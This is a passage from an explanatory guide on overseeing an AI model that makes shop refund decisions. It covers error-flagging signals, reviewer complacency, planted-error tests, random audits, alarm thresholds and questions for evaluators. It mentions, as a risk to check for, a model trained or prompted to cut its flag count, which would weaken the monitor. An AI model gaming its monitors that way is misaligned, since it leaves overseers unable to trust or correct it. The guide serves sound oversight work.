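A more accurate assistant can make the reviews worse, because a larger share of the flags will be false. With two signals and a 10% error rate, half of the flagged decisions are wrong, so the employee has good reason to look closely. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1% and the signals stay the same, only 8% of the flagged decisions are wrong. The employee then sees about 11 false flags for every real error and may start approving flagged cases without reading them.

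A little carelessness in review can cancel the benefit of a second signal. Two signals flag 880 of the 1,000 errors and miss 120. If the employee overlooks a tenth of the flagged errors, another 88 get through, for a total of 208. With one signal and an employee who overlooks none of the flagged errors, 200 would get through.

To measure how often the employee catches errors in flagged cases, the shop can plant known errors among them, with payments disabled. If the employee catches 45 of 50, the true rate is probably between 78% and 97%. When the rate falls, the shop can remove the signal that raises the most false flags for each error it catches, or stop flagging reversible decisions that involve little money.

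### A monitoring routine

| Check | When | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Audit a random sample of accepted decisions | Every month | Errors that all signals missed |
| Track each signal's flag rate and how often only one signal flags | Every day | A signal that has changed or stopped working |
| Send test requests with known answers | After any change to a policy, document or model | Outdated documents and gaps between checks |
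| Repeat the independence test | After every model change | Errors that the signals now both miss |
| Count the errors that only one signal caught | Every few months | A signal that no longer justifies its cost |

The audit matters most, because without it the shop learns of a missed error only if a customer complains. If 1.5% of accepted decisions are wrong, 500 audits would find about 7 errors, giving a 95% confidence interval for the error rate of roughly 0.6% to 2.9%. That interval is wide, but after four months, 2,000 audits with 29 errors would narrow it to between 1.0% and 2.1%.

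The shop also needs a rule for when to investigate. If it investigates whenever a month's 500 audits find 13 or more errors, it will have a false alarm in about 4% of months. In any one month, the rule would detect a doubling of the error rate about 70% of the time. It would detect the outdated return policy, which raises the error rate to 3.6%, more than 90% of the time, assuming the auditor works from the current policy and not the assistant's copy. The auditor also shouldn't see the assistant's verdict or its confidence.

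Audits also let us estimate how many errors the signals miss. Seven errors in 500 audits correspond to about 115 among the 8,242 accepted decisions. If the employee found 880 errors among the flagged decisions, the two signals missed about 115 of 995 errors, or 12%.

A random sample gives little information about small groups. If 5% of customers write in Bengali, 500 audits will include only about 25 of their cases. The shop should audit an extra 100 cases from each small group that matters. If the error rate in one of them is 23%, as in the earlier example, those 100 audits will make the problem obvious.

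The rate at which the signals disagree is a weak indicator of failure by itself. In the running example, the signals disagree on about 10% of decisions, with one flagging the decision and the other passing it. If the second signal breaks and passes everything, the disagreement rate rises only to 12.5%, but the second signal's flag rate drops from 12.5% to zero. It is therefore safer to track both disagreement and flag rates. Neither would change in the case of the outdated policy, so the system may be unsafe even when both are stable.

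To see what each signal contributes, the shop can count the errors that only that signal flagged. The employee has already found these errors, so the shop's records are enough unless a flag changes what happens next, for instance by making the agent try again. In that case, the shop can switch the signal off for a random share of small refunds and audit all of them.

### Questions for judging a deployed system

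Someone who has to judge a system that another company built can learn a lot from these questions.

1. What share of accepted decisions did a random audit find to be wrong, and how many decisions did it cover?
2. Of the errors used to test the signals, how many did every signal miss? An overall agreement rate does not answer this.
3. Which documents, models and labelled cases do the signals have in common?
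4. What is the error rate for the language, topic or customer group where the system does worst?
5. Has anyone trained the model or rewritten its prompt to reduce the number of flags, and which signal did they leave out of that work?
6. What did the builders test again after the last model update, and what had changed?
7. How many more errors would get through if they removed each signal?
8. How many planted errors do the human reviewers catch, and how many flags does each reviewer handle in a day?
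9. Who is responsible for the final error rate, and can that person stop the system?
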